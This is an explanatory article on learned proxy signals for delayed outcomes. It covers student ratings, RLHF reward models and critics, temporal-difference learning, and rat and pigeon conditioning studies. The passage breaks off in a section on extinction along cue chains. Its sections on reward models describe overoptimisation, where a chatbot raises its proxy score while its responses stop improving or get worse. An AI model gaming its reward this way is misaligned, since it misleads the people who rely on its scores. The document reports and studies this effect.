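# Learned reward signals as stand-ins for delayed outcomes, and how they decay

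## What a delayed outcome is and what can stand in for it

A delayed outcome is a result that matters but becomes known only long after the behaviour that caused it. Animals, people and machine-learning systems often learn instead from an earlier signal that has come to predict the outcome. In psychology, the standard examples are stimuli, such as a light or a tone, that an animal will work for because food used to follow them. In artificial intelligence (AI), examples include the reward models that developers use to train chatbots. Either kind of signal is useful only while it still predicts the outcome, and it can fail in more than one way.

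Suppose a tutor teaches fractions at a school that wants its pupils to remember them a year from now. The delayed outcome is the pupils' score on a test next summer. That score comes too late to help the tutor plan tomorrow's lesson, so the school asks pupils to rate each lesson right after it ends, and the tutor changes whatever they rate badly. The rating is a proxy, a signal that is available earlier or is easier to collect than the delayed outcome and is used in its place.

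This proxy may be unreliable. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random. Introductory calculus professors with high student ratings tended to improve their students' results in that course but worsen them in the later courses that build on it. The professor who contributed least to results in the later courses had the sixth-best student ratings. Kornell and Hausman (2016), in *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?*, found only one other study with random assignment and compulsory follow-up courses, at Bocconi University in Italy, and its results were similar. Two institutions are weak evidence for a general rule, and early measures sometimes do match later ones. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates with access to AI tools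 scored higher on an immediate test and kept the advantage a week later, though a week is a much shorter delay than a year.

Developers of software tutors face the same choice as the school. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) trained a tutor on two early scores: a prediction of whether the pupil's next answer would be correct, and a language model's marks for teaching quality. It left longer-term learning to future work. Success during practice may not carry over to later tests. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a form of maths practice built around mastery. More pupils got three answers right in a row, but the practice did not by itself improve their results on a later test.

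### Why late outcomes are hard to learn from

Suppose the tutor gives forty lessons a year and makes fifty remarks in each. By next summer the tutor has made 2,000 remarks, but each pupil has only one test score. If the tutor tries a new method in September, the test results come the following summer, after dozens of other changes. Getting four sets of results takes four years, and by then the pupils and perhaps the syllabus are different. Ratings, by contrast, come forty times a year. Researchers are also drawn to what they can measure soon. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of tutoring by large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), found far less evidence on durable learning than on short-term teaching quality and task performance.

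Besides the delay, another problem is how to divide the credit for a single score among 2,000 remarks, many of which may have made no difference. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem and trace it to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that each final success involves a vast number of internal decisions.

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) measures delay as the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome. By this measure, a delay can be long even if little time passes. For example, a chatbot writing a 500-word answer chooses hundreds of words before anyone can score the whole answer. As the number of steps grows, the possible paths from action to outcome multiply, and it becomes harder to tell which action mattered.

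Sometimes an early action helps only if the right actions follow it, as when a player in a game must pick up a key long before reaching the door it opens. Teaching common denominators in October is similar, because the lesson helps only if later lessons use it. In other cases the early action has already settled the result, and the learner finds out late. The decisions in between change very little, so the learner has to ignore them. Pignatelli and colleagues note that most methods of assigning credit are badly suited to this second kind of case because they favour whatever came just before the outcome. A tutor who sees good scores in June and credits the revision week in May may be making the same mistake.

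Delay is a separate problem from sparsity, although writers often conflate the two. Actions may affect a delayed outcome often and strongly. When rewards are sparse, almost nothing the learner does changes the result, so there would be little to learn from even if the result came immediately. Individual actions can also deserve little credit because many courses of action lead to the same outcome. A year of teaching, for example, can go many different ways and end in the same score, in which case no single lesson was indispensable.

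### The basic terms

The vocabulary for these problems comes mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. A reward is a number that scores how good or bad the latest step was. A policy is the rule for choosing actions. Formally, it assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. When the learner is a chatbot, the policy is the language model, and its actions are the words or word fragments it writes.

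The learner's aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of rewards from now on:

Zₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.99 per lesson, a reward forty lessons away counts about two thirds as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation s is the return the learner can expect from there under its policy, v(s) = E[Zₜ | s], where E is the average over everything that might happen. A value estimate is a learned prediction of this value.

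Reward and value can have opposite signs. Suppose a hard drill bores a pupil today, for a reward of −1, and brings a reward of +10 at next summer's test. If later rewards count in full, the drill's return is 9. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) distinguish what people want for its own sake, which reward should express, from what they want because of what it leads to, which shows up in value.

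A reward model is a learned substitute for a reward. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a neural network that takes a prompt and a finished response and returns a single number. Developers usually train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, and then train the chatbot to score highly on it. Lambert's textbook on this method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective".

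To measure how far a proxy has strayed, a researcher needs something to compare it with. Asking people to judge responses at every stage of training is expensive, so researchers often treat a score, called the gold reward, as the truth. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They could then track both the gold and proxy scores during training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) uses the same setup. The word "gold" can mislead, because the reward counts as the truth only by convention within one experiment. It approximates people's judgements of a response, and those judgements are themselves a proxy for what happened to those people later.

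Researchers also need to know how far training has moved the policy. For this they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs. For a trained policy P and a starting policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

with the sum running over all possible outputs x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the starting policy gives two answers equally often and the trained policy gives the first of them 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.37 nats. If the trained policy always gives the first answer, it is about 0.69, and if training has changed nothing it is zero. KL divergence is a rough measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move away from its start without gaining any reward, and that a very small but well-aimed shift can change behaviour substantially.

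### What ties each stand-in to the outcome

An animal that has repeatedly seen a light just before food will later work to turn on the light. Psychologists call the light a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that was neutral at first but now strengthens behaviour because it was paired with something already rewarding. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes such a stimulus as an acquired reward, which the animal seeks at least partly for its own sake. The psychologist B. F. Skinner counted money, praise and high school grades as conditioned reinforcers for people. The animal learns the link between light and food from its own experience, and each time the light appears, it gets new evidence about whether food still follows.

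A value estimate does a similar job inside a learning program by providing a number now for rewards that come later. For a chatbot, the value estimate of a half-written answer predicts the finished answer's score. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) explains that developers settle for an estimate because an exact figure would require playing out every possible way of finishing the answer, with the probability and reward of each. They train a second neural network, the critic, to make the estimate. The critic is trained on the rewards that the program goes on to collect, which tie its predictions to the outcome. If the critic predicted 6 and the answer scored 4, training lowers its next prediction for a similar answer.

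A value estimate holds for a particular policy. Picking up the key is worth a lot only if the player goes on to open the door. If the policy changes, the critic's estimates usually stay the same until someone retrains it. The critic also learns to predict whatever reward the program receives. If that reward is the pupils' rating, even a perfect value estimate only forecasts ratings, so it predicts next summer's test no better than the ratings do.

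A reward model is even more loosely tied to the delayed outcome. It is trained on human judgements of responses, and a judge who compares two pieces of advice rarely knows how either would turn out, so the data reflect the delayed outcome only as far as the judge foresaw it. Judges do try to look ahead. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a buyer who chooses between two cars by how well they expect each to age. A reward model trained on such choices can learn people's expectations of later benefit as if they were benefits already received.

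The tutor could have all of these at once. The tutor may have come to enjoy seeing smiling faces in the classroom because pupils who smiled used to do well. Halfway through a lesson, the tutor may also have a sense of how the class will do in June, corrected over the years against past June results. And the school might buy software trained on old rating forms to score a lesson plan before anyone teaches it. Only the software can run for years without anyone checking its scores against how pupils do.

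### Two meanings of decay

When people say that a learned signal has decayed, they may mean that it has lost its power to reinforce. If a light that used to be followed by food keeps appearing without it, an animal gradually stops working for the light, which psychologists call extinction. They may also mean that the signal still reinforces behaviour as strongly as ever but no longer tracks the outcome. For example, a chatbot trained with a reward model can keep changing in ways that raise its score while its responses get no better, or get worse.

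The tutor's ratings could decay in either sense. Perhaps high ratings pleased the tutor because well-rated classes used to do well in June. If those classes then do no better than the others for several years, the tutor may stop caring about ratings, and they will no longer affect the lessons. Or the tutor may still care about ratings and find that jokes and easy exercises raise them, so the ratings climb while the June scores fall.

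Training itself can make a signal stop tracking its outcome. The policy moves towards outputs that the proxy scores too highly, so the proxy score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. The cause can also lie outside the learner. New pupils may judge lessons by other standards, or the examiners may start to test something else, and ratings then predict the result less well even if the tutor teaches as before. Such a change over time in how well a proxy tracks its outcome is proxy drift.

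Extinction is at least a form of correction, since the animal stops responding to a light that no longer leads to food. It happens only if the learner detects that the food is missing and changes in response. A frozen reward model, which developers do not update while they train the policy against it, meets neither condition. It gets no information about outcomes, and its score for a given response stays the same throughout training.

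An observer would also notice the two kinds of decay at different times. An animal in extinction presses the lever less, and an observer can count the presses. A tutor whose ratings no longer track learning still looks successful on the only measure available early, and so does a chatbot whose score from an outdated reward model is rising. To discover the failure, someone has to measure the delayed outcome, or at least something closer to it than the proxy.

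## How a neutral signal becomes rewarding

Most psychological studies of how a signal becomes rewarding have used rats and pigeons, with lights and tones that mean nothing to the animal at first.

### The lever test

The standard experiment has two stages. First, the experimenter repeatedly turns on a light and then delivers food, whatever the rat does. Then the rat is given a new lever that turns on the light but delivers no food. If the rat learns to press it, the light has reinforced the pressing. Rats also press levers for no particular reason, so experimenters need a comparison. *The amygdala*, a review of a brain region involved in this learning, describes a version with a second lever that does nothing.

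In *Elements of a compound elicit little conditioned reinforcement*, González, Seitz and colleagues used 24 rats to test whether part of a learned cue is rewarding on its own. Over four days, 32 times a day, a tone and a flashing light came on together for ten seconds, followed by a sucrose pellet. The rats then had access to a lever for two half-hour sessions. Those whose lever turned on both the tone and the light pressed much more than control rats, whose lever produced a sound that had never come before food. But rats whose lever produced only the tone pressed no more than the controls, which suggests that the tone had little rewarding effect without the light.

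A neutral signal paired with food dependably becomes rewarding. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* tested this effect in more than 1,500 rats. During training, a lever slid into the cage just before food arrived. The rats later learned to poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, though some worked much harder than others. Those that worked hardest were "sign-trackers", rats that had gone to the lever during training instead of to the place where the food arrived.

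An older method gave less conclusive evidence. In 1938 the psychologist B. R. Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that produced a food pellet and a click together. He then stopped the food for all the rats but kept the click for only some of them. Those rats kept pressing for longer than the others, which suggests that the click had become a reinforcer.

González and colleagues describe another explanation, generalisation decrement, which is the weakening of a learned response when conditions differ from those of training. The food had stopped for all the rats, but those that still heard the click were in conditions closer to training than those in silence, and they may have kept pressing for that reason alone. Teaching the animal a new response avoids this problem, because there is no old habit to persist. This stricter test is still rare outside the laboratory. *Function matters*, a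 review of research on clicker training, found only one study that used a clicker to teach animals a new behaviour, and that behaviour closely resembled one they already knew.

### Learning from prediction errors

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known formal account of how a cue gains value in 1972. If V is the value of the cue and R is the value of the food that follows it, each pairing changes V as follows:

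V ← V + α(R − V)

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. The difference R − V is the prediction error, or how much better the result was than the animal expected from the cue. Suppose the food is worth 10 and α is 0.2. The cue's value goes from 0 to 2, then to 3.6, then to 4.88, and after ten pairings it is about 8.9. The steps shrink because the food becomes less surprising. If food follows the cue only half the time, the value fluctuates around 5.

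When several cues appear together, the Rescorla-Wagner model subtracts their combined value from R. A new cue therefore gains no value if the cues beside it already predict the food, an effect called blocking.

The rule has a gap, however. It counts only the reward that actually arrives, so a tone that comes before a light, with no food afterwards, should gain no value. In experiments such tones do gain value, as long as the light has some already. Temporal-difference learning closes the gap by counting the next prediction as well as the reward. Its prediction error, written δ, is

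δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the current situation, s′ is the next one, r is the reward received in moving from s to s′, and γ is the discount factor. After each step, the learner updates its value estimate with V(s) ← V(s) + αδ.

Suppose a tone comes first, then a light, then the click of a feeder, and then food worth 10. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 0.5, and let nothing follow the food. The values then develop like this:

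| After run | Tone | Light | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| Many | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first run, only the click gains value, because it comes right before the food. On the second run, the light leads to a click that is now worth 5, so δ at the light is 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the light's value rises by half of that. The tone gains value only on the third run, because the light that follows it is worth nothing until then. Value moves back one step at a time, from the outcome to the earliest cue that predicts it.

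The values stop changing at 10, 9 and 8.1. The food now produces no prediction error, since 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, and neither does the light or the click. Only the tone still produces one. If it comes at unpredictable moments, the learner expects roughly nothing just before it, so the error is 0.9 × 8.1 − 0 = 7.29.

That error can reinforce an action. Suppose a lever now turns on the tone, and the animal does not yet expect anything from pressing it. When the animal presses the lever, the tone sounds, δ jumps to 7.29, and the animal becomes more likely to press again. In this account, δ both corrects the value estimate and strengthens whatever the animal has just done. This happens when the tone sounds, three steps before any food could arrive, so the animal does not have to work out later which of its actions led to the food. If the food never comes, the later errors turn negative and the tone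 gradually loses its value. Value estimates in language-model training use the same arithmetic.

### Whether the cue is wanted for itself

A rat that presses a lever for a light may want the light itself, or it may expect food to follow. One way to tell is to make the food unappealing before the test. *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation of the unconditioned stimulus* (Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues, 2005) describes such a test in rats that had learned that a cue came before sugar water. By Rigoli's account, the rats next received the sugar with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so the sugar lost its appeal. The rats still pressed for the cue, which they should have had no reason to do if they had been pressing only in the hope of sugar. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in its own right.

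Temporal-difference learning predicts this result. It stores the light's value as a number, which psychologists call a cached value, without recording what the light led to. Spoiling the sugar therefore doesn't change the number until the animal sees the light again and learns what now follows. Similarly, a tutor who has come to enjoy smiling faces might keep enjoying them after the school abolished next summer's test.

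Burke, Franz and colleagues (2007), in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*, repeated the finding with flavoured pellets. They made one group of rats ill after meals of the pellets until the rats refused to eat them, and then removed the food cup from the chamber. The rats worked more for the cue than for a control cue, and the aversion to the pellets made no detectable difference. However, the preference for the cue was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The study used forty rats in total, and groups that small could hide a moderate effect of the aversion.

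Burke and colleagues also used blocking to try to create the opposite kind of cue, one that predicted a particular food but had no general value of its own. For example, after a light had come to predict grape pellets, they added a sound to it and delivered banana pellets, which the rats liked equally well. Because the rats already expected something just as good, they could learn only about the change in flavour from the sound. In a test with five rats, this sound also reinforced responding. A cue can apparently work through its own stored value or through the particular food it brings to mind.

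In second-order conditioning, a new cue precedes one that already predicts food. Rescorla (1980) first presented a visual cue before food, then a tone before the visual cue, without food. The animals began to respond to the tone, which the temporal-difference rule can explain because the visual cue had value to pass back. After Rescorla devalued the food, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but still responded to the tone. *Do rats learn conditional independence?* cites the same pattern from earlier work by Peter Holland and Rescorla.

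Rigoli infers that the first cue is partly a means to food and partly an end, while the tone is only an end. However, Rescorla measured what the animals did when a cue appeared, and Parkinson and colleagues measured how hard rats would work to make one appear. No one has spoiled the food and then tested whether a second-order cue can teach lever pressing. *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* also lists several conditioning studies with contrary results, and *Understanding Associative Learning Through Higher-Order Conditioning* cautions that animals may link the second cue to the food.

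Long training makes some habits independent of the food's value, but Holland found that rats' responses to a food signal still depended on that value after extended training. An animal can therefore treat the same light as a forecast of food when deciding whether to go to the food cup and as a reward when deciding whether to press a lever. It is safer to say the light is "wanted for itself" when describing the lever pressing than when describing the approach to the food cup.

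The order of events also matters. *Preconditioned cues have no value* first presented rats with cue A followed by cue B, when B meant nothing, and only later paired B with food. A rat could combine these facts to infer that A leads to food. The rats pressed a lever to get B, but they pressed no more for A than for a control cue. The temporal-difference rule predicts this result, because B had no value to pass back when A preceded it. Knowing that a cue leads to food does not seem to be enough to make the cue reinforcing.

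### What gives a cue its strength

The simplest factor is how reliably food follows. James Mazur, who studied choice in pigeons, combined reliability with delay in a formula for a cue's value:

V = Σ Pᵢ / (1 + KDᵢ)

Pᵢ is the probability that food arrives after a delay of Dᵢ, and K sets how quickly value falls as the delay grows. With K at 1, a light that always brings food after ten seconds is worth 1/11, or about 0.091, as *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* calculates for one of its experiments. If the light brought food only half the time, its value would be about 0.045. The formula helps explain why pigeons often choose an option that gives less food overall if a reliable light signals when food is coming.

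Whether a cue becomes rewarding depends on more than how reliably food follows it. David Egger and Neal Miller (1962) turned on one cue, then added a second, and ended both as the food arrived. Food followed both cues every time, yet rats later learned to press a lever only when the earlier cue was the reward. Egger and Miller argued that the second cue was redundant because the first already predicted the food. González and colleagues suggest that the difference may instead have arisen because the cues started at different intervals before the food, or because the earlier cue, presented alone, more closely resembled the start of the original sequence.

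In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed that what counts is how much a cue shortens the expected wait. This is the delay reduction hypothesis. Let T be the average time to food from the start of a round of choices, and let t be the time to food once a cue comes on. The cue's strength depends on T − t, and an animal should divide its responses between two options in proportion:

share for A = (T − tA) / [(T − tA) + (T − tB)]

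A pigeon can peck at two keys. Pecks on one sometimes turn on a red light, after which food takes 30 seconds on average, and pecks on the other sometimes turn on a green light, after which food takes 90. The lights come on equally often, and the pigeon waits 60 seconds on average for one of them. Food then takes another 60 seconds on average, so at the start it is 120 seconds away. The red light cuts that wait by 90 seconds and the green light by 30. If the pigeon divides its pecks in proportion to these reductions, it should make 75% of them on the red key.

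If the first wait lasts five minutes instead of one, T becomes 360 seconds, the reductions become 330 and 270, and the predicted share for red drops to 55%. Both lights bring food as quickly as before, but after such a long wait either one signals a large drop in the time left until food. Like δ, delay reduction measures how much the cue changes the animal's prospects.

Researchers disagree about whether animals will also work for a cue that merely appears more often. In *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006) varied how often each of two options gave pigeons a food signal, while keeping the food rate the same. The pigeons' choices followed the signal rate, which delay reduction theory has no term to explain. But *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review, found that adding cues during the final wait for food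 did not make an option more attractive, and if anything made it less so. Such cues do not bring the food closer. *An evaluation of methods for studying the effects of conditioned reinforcement* (Morris, Vollmer and Dallery, 2023) reports that people responded much less to signal rate than Shahan's pigeons had. The effect of frequency alone seems to depend on the procedure, and there is stronger evidence that animals will work for a cue that signals an improvement.

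### Strengthening behaviour or pointing the way

The explanation so far assumes that a cue strengthens whatever behaviour produces it. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, doubts this and suggests that cues may work as signposts. A driver who sees a sign for the airport stays on the same road, even if the sign itself is not a reward. On this view, a rat presses for the light because the light has marked the way to food.

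Shahan relies partly on tests of resistance to change. Experimenters disrupt a behaviour, for example by feeding the animal beforehand, and see how well it holds up. Behaviour that has earned a lot of food tends to hold up better, which many researchers take as a sign of greater strength. If cues strengthened behaviour as food does, more or better cues should also make it hold up better, but Shahan finds that they appear not to. He also asks whether even food strengthens behaviour or only guides it. In an experiment by Christian Krägeloh and colleagues, pigeons that got food in one place were more likely to get the next food in another, and they learned to move on instead of repeating the response that had just earned food.

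*Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment* (2024) defends a revised idea of strength against such findings. The pigeon experiment also has another possible explanation, since the experimenters rewarded moving on and food could have strengthened that behavior. Work by Ben Williams and Roger Dunn, described in *Conditioned Reinforcement* (2014), answers the findings more directly. When animals were learning to tell two stimuli apart, a cue that had come with food could substitute for food in teaching them. The chapter also reports that learning is slower without such a cue.

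Experiments that spoil the food also pose a problem for the signpost view. If a light only shows the way to sugar, a rat that now avoids sugar should stop pressing for the light. Parkinson and colleagues found that rats kept pressing, and Burke and colleagues found the same in a chamber with no food cup. A defender of the signpost view could answer that the light still signals something good in general, but that comes close to admitting that the light has value of its own. The tests of resistance to change, however, are evidence against the stronger claim that a cue strengthens behaviour just as food does. Both sets of results fit a middle position in which cues reinforce behaviour a little on their own and also guide the animal towards food.

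The information itself may matter as well. Animals will work for a signal that indicates whether food is coming, even when the signal has no effect on the food. Supporters of conditioned reinforcement attribute this to the signal that food is coming, because it has been paired with food. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* (2022) contrasts this explanation with the idea that reducing uncertainty is rewarding in itself, and points out that if conditioned reinforcement is the explanation, the signal that no food is coming should matter too.

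Whether a neutral signal becomes rewarding in itself or only indicates that food is closer remains an open question. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026) studied cooperative responses with delayed rewards and found different effects depending on whether a stimulus filled the delay. It offers both explanations: the stimulus may have been a conditioned reinforcer that bridged the delay, or it may have signaled that food was closer. In a temporal-difference program, the programmer settles the question by writing a rule that makes the prediction error, δ, strengthen the preceding action.

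### Rigoli's account of acquired rewards

Rigoli's review incorporates these findings into a theory of how animals and people plan. A planner needs beliefs about what leads to what and a reward function, which assigns a worth to each outcome. Food has worth from birth, but a light must first be paired with food, which gives it a cached value. That value then enters the reward function, so the planner treats the light as worth reaching. Rigoli argues that anyone who allows the reward function to be learned at all must allow cached values into it, though a critic might object that they don't belong there by definition.

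Rigoli suggests that this way of learning evolved because it saves effort. No one can plan a chess game by tracing every possible continuation, and hunting was probably no simpler to plan. Money is useful in so many situations that seeking it is easier than working out each time what it will buy.

The theory also covers unpleasant cues and cues that signal the absence of a reward or punishment. Rats avoid pressing a lever that turns on a cue they associate with electric shock, and they prefer options that turn on a cue for safety. Pigeons tend to avoid a signal that has meant no food. One explanation is that the effect depends on the sign of the prediction error, so a cue becomes attractive if it meant things would go better than expected and unpleasant if it meant they would go worse.

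A neutral signal may also become rewarding without being directly paired with a reward. In a 2008 study that Rigoli discusses, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, but could not see what those children did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. Rigoli thinks the children may have inferred that the others wanted the discs and then come to want them too, a process he calls imitative incentive learning. He considers studies of this kind the best evidence for the process so far, but there are few of them.

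Much of the theory is still untested. Researchers have rarely tested the Rescorla–Wagner rule and related models in experiments where animals work for a cue, and most of these models do not separate a cue's cached value from what the animal knows about the food it predicts. González and colleagues ask whether the value in these equations is proportional to a cue's power to reinforce. Skinner's idea that money and praise are especially strong because they have been paired with many different rewards has at best modest experimental support. No one has tested whether longer training makes a conditioned reinforcer more resistant to devaluation of the food it was paired with.

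## How an acquired reward fades without the outcome

The rule that gives a cue its value also predicts how the cue loses it. If the food stops, R in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is 0, and each appearance of the cue changes its value like this:

V ← V + α(0 − V) = (1 − α)V

The cue keeps the same fraction of its value each time. After n appearances without food, what remains is

V(n) = V(0)(1 − α)ⁿ

With a learning rate α of 0.1, each trial without the outcome removes a tenth of the remaining value, leaving about 35% after 10 trials and about 10% after 22. At a learning rate of 0.2, the cue that reached about 8.9 after ten pairings would fall to just under 1 after ten trials without food.

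In this formula, n counts appearances of the cue, and time alone has no effect. A light that stays off produces no prediction and so no prediction error. If a rat goes a year without seeing the light, the rule leaves the light's value unchanged.

### One pairing in ten

If food follows a cue with probability p, the cue's value V changes by an average of α(pR − V) on each trial. This change is zero when V equals pR, so the expected value settles there. For example, a cue that is followed by food worth 1 on a tenth of its appearances ends up worth 0.1 on average.

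Suppose food comes on exactly every tenth trial, with α at 0.1, and let H be the value just after a food trial. Nine trials without food reduce it to 0.9⁹H, or about 0.387H. The next food trial raises it to 0.9 × 0.387H + 0.1, which must equal H if the cycle repeats. H is therefore about 0.15, and the value falls to about 0.06 just before the next food trial.

A different learning rate changes the size of the swing but leaves the average where it was:

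| Learning rate | Lowest value | Highest value | Trials without food until less than 10% of any starting value is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 0.105 | 230 |

A slow learner holds a steadier value for the cue between pairings but takes much longer to notice that the food has stopped for good. At any learning rate, a cue followed by food one time in ten cannot keep the value of a cue that is always followed by food. Food on every second trial keeps the value near a half, between 0.47 and 0.53 when α is 0.1. The rule therefore gives no minimum rate of pairing that is enough. A cue worth 0.1 may still be worth working for if the animal has nothing better to do, but the animal will choose a cue worth 0.2 over it.

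In this calculation, a cue's value depends on how likely food is to follow it, so a cue that appears rarely but is always followed by food should keep its full value. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* cites research in which starlings' preference for an option declined little when its food signal became less frequent.

The calculation also treats every trial without food as evidence that food does not follow, which is different from not knowing the result. If a tutor gives forty lessons before seeing one set of test scores, the lack of scores after the first thirty-nine is not evidence that those lessons failed. A learner that updates only when a result arrives would keep its old value until then, and a frozen reward model never updates.

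### Persistence after occasional food

Under this rule, a cue that was less reliably followed by food should stop producing responses sooner once the food stops. Suppose one cue was always followed by food worth 10 and another only half the time, so that their values start at 10 and about 5. Suppose also that the animal stops responding once a cue's value drops below 1. With α at 0.1 and no more food, the first cue reaches that point after 22 trials and the second after 16.

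Animals often keep responding to a cue for longer after the outcome stops if the outcome had followed the cue only some of the time, rather than every time. Psychologists call this the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Hilton (1967), in *Partial Reinforcement of a Conditioned Emotional Response*, studied it in rats that had learned to stop pressing a bar during a cue for something unpleasant. The cue suppressed their pressing for longer in extinction if the unpleasant event had followed it only some of the time.

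Gore (1966) describes one explanation, that occasional reinforcement teaches an animal to expect a success after a failure. Simple probability shows why that might slow extinction. If food has followed a random one trial in ten, nine failures in a row will occur by chance about 39% of the time, and the probability falls below 5% only at 29 failures in a row. For an animal that has always received food, even one failure is unlike anything in its training. Gore also reports the objection that the theory is hard to test because almost any result can be redescribed in terms of expectancy.

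It is less clear that occasional pairing makes a conditioned reinforcer last. In *Reinforcement schedules and bar pressing*, Wike and Platt used a 1959 procedure in which pressing a bar gave access to a runway. They found no significant difference between training with food on every trial and training with food on only some trials. Adding a buzzer to the runway access also made no significant difference, so it is doubtful that the buzzer reinforced the pressing at all.

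Under the rule, a cue that is rarely paired with the outcome has little value. In animals, rare pairing can also delay extinction beyond what the rule predicts, so they keep responding to the cue long after the outcome has stopped following it. This persistence does not show that the cue has a high value.

### Rats that stopped working for a sound

Extinction experiments usually measure whether an animal still salivates at a cue or goes to the food cup. An animal that has stopped doing so may still find the cue rewarding. An experiment published in 2011 tested this with 20 rats, two of which were excluded because of an equipment fault.

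The rats first heard two sounds, a tone and a white noise, for 15 seconds each. One sound always ended with three food pellets and the other never did. Each sound played 18 times a session for six sessions, which made 108 pairings with food. By the end, the rats put their noses into the food cup about 120 times a session during the food sound and about a third as often during the other.

The experimenters then divided the rats into two groups of nine. For seven sessions, the extinction group heard each sound 18 times per session without food. The comparison group spent the same time in the chamber and heard the control sound just as often, but not the food sound. In the last session, the extinction group went to the food cup fewer than ten times during the food sound, no more than during the control sound. Under the formula, with a learning rate of 0.1, the food sound would lose practically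 all its value after these 126 trials.

Finally, both groups had three one-hour sessions with two levers they had never used. One lever turned on the tone for a second and the other turned on the noise, and neither produced food. Rats in the comparison group pressed twice as often for the food sound as for the control sound. Rats in the extinction group pressed about equally for both, so the food sound no longer worked as a reward for them or drew them to the food cup.

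Earlier experiments had given reason to expect a different outcome. Delamater (1996) trained rats with a noise and a light as cues for food, extinguished their approach to the food cup for one of the cues, and then presented each cue while the rats worked a lever or chain for food or sugar. The extinguished cue increased their responding as much as the other cue did. Such results had suggested that extinction suppresses a particular response but leaves the link between cue and food intact.

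The 2011 experiment fits the simpler view that extinction lowers the cue's overall strength. To reconcile the two findings, the experimenters proposed that each effect of a cue needs a different minimum strength. An extinguished cue might be strong enough to speed up work already under way but too weak to make a rat press a new lever. The idea is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results it explains. With nine rats per group, the experiment could also have missed a small remaining preference for the old food sound.

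### Weakening a cue without changing the food

In the rat experiment, the food sound never came with food again. Dunn, Williams and Royalty (1987), in *Devaluation of stimuli contingent on choice*, weakened a cue while it still led to food. Their pigeons chose between two keys. Pecking either key sometimes turned on that key's signal, which led to food. The two signals lasted equally long. The experimenters then interrupted the choice period with 15-second intervals when the birds could not earn food.

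The pigeons made a smaller share of their pecks on whichever key's signal accompanied these spells. The more often the spells came, the larger the drop.

The effect came from the signal's history of appearing without food. Dunn and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. Dislike of being interrupted could not explain the effect, because spells with an unfamiliar signal did not change the birds' choices. Nor could punishment of the pecks that brought on the spells, because it made no difference whether the spells depended on pecking.

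In a further test, the spells came after the birds had eaten on the left side. The left key lost the most value when its own signal accompanied the spell, but it also lost some when the right key's signal did. The delay or the lack of food after a meal may therefore have had some effect too.

Under the rule, the empty spells lower p. A signal that appears once with food and once without has a p of one half, even if food still follows every time the pigeon earns the signal by choice. A defender of the signpost view could say instead that the signal had become a less reliable guide to food. Either way, the pigeons' choices depended on everything that had happened while the signal was on, including events unrelated to choosing that key.

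### How a loss travels back along a chain

If an early cue has value because it leads to a later one, weakening the later cue should eventually weaken the early one. Temporal-difference learning predicts that the loss moves back one step at a time, as the gain did. Take the earlier sequence of tone, light and click after long training, with the same γ and α. Suppose an experimenter plays the click alone, without food, until it is worth nothing, and then runs the whole sequence without food:

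| After run | Tone | Light | Click |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

On the first run, the light is followed by a worthless click and loses half its value. The tone's value doesn't start to fall until the second run, because the light was still worth 9 when it followed the tone on the first.

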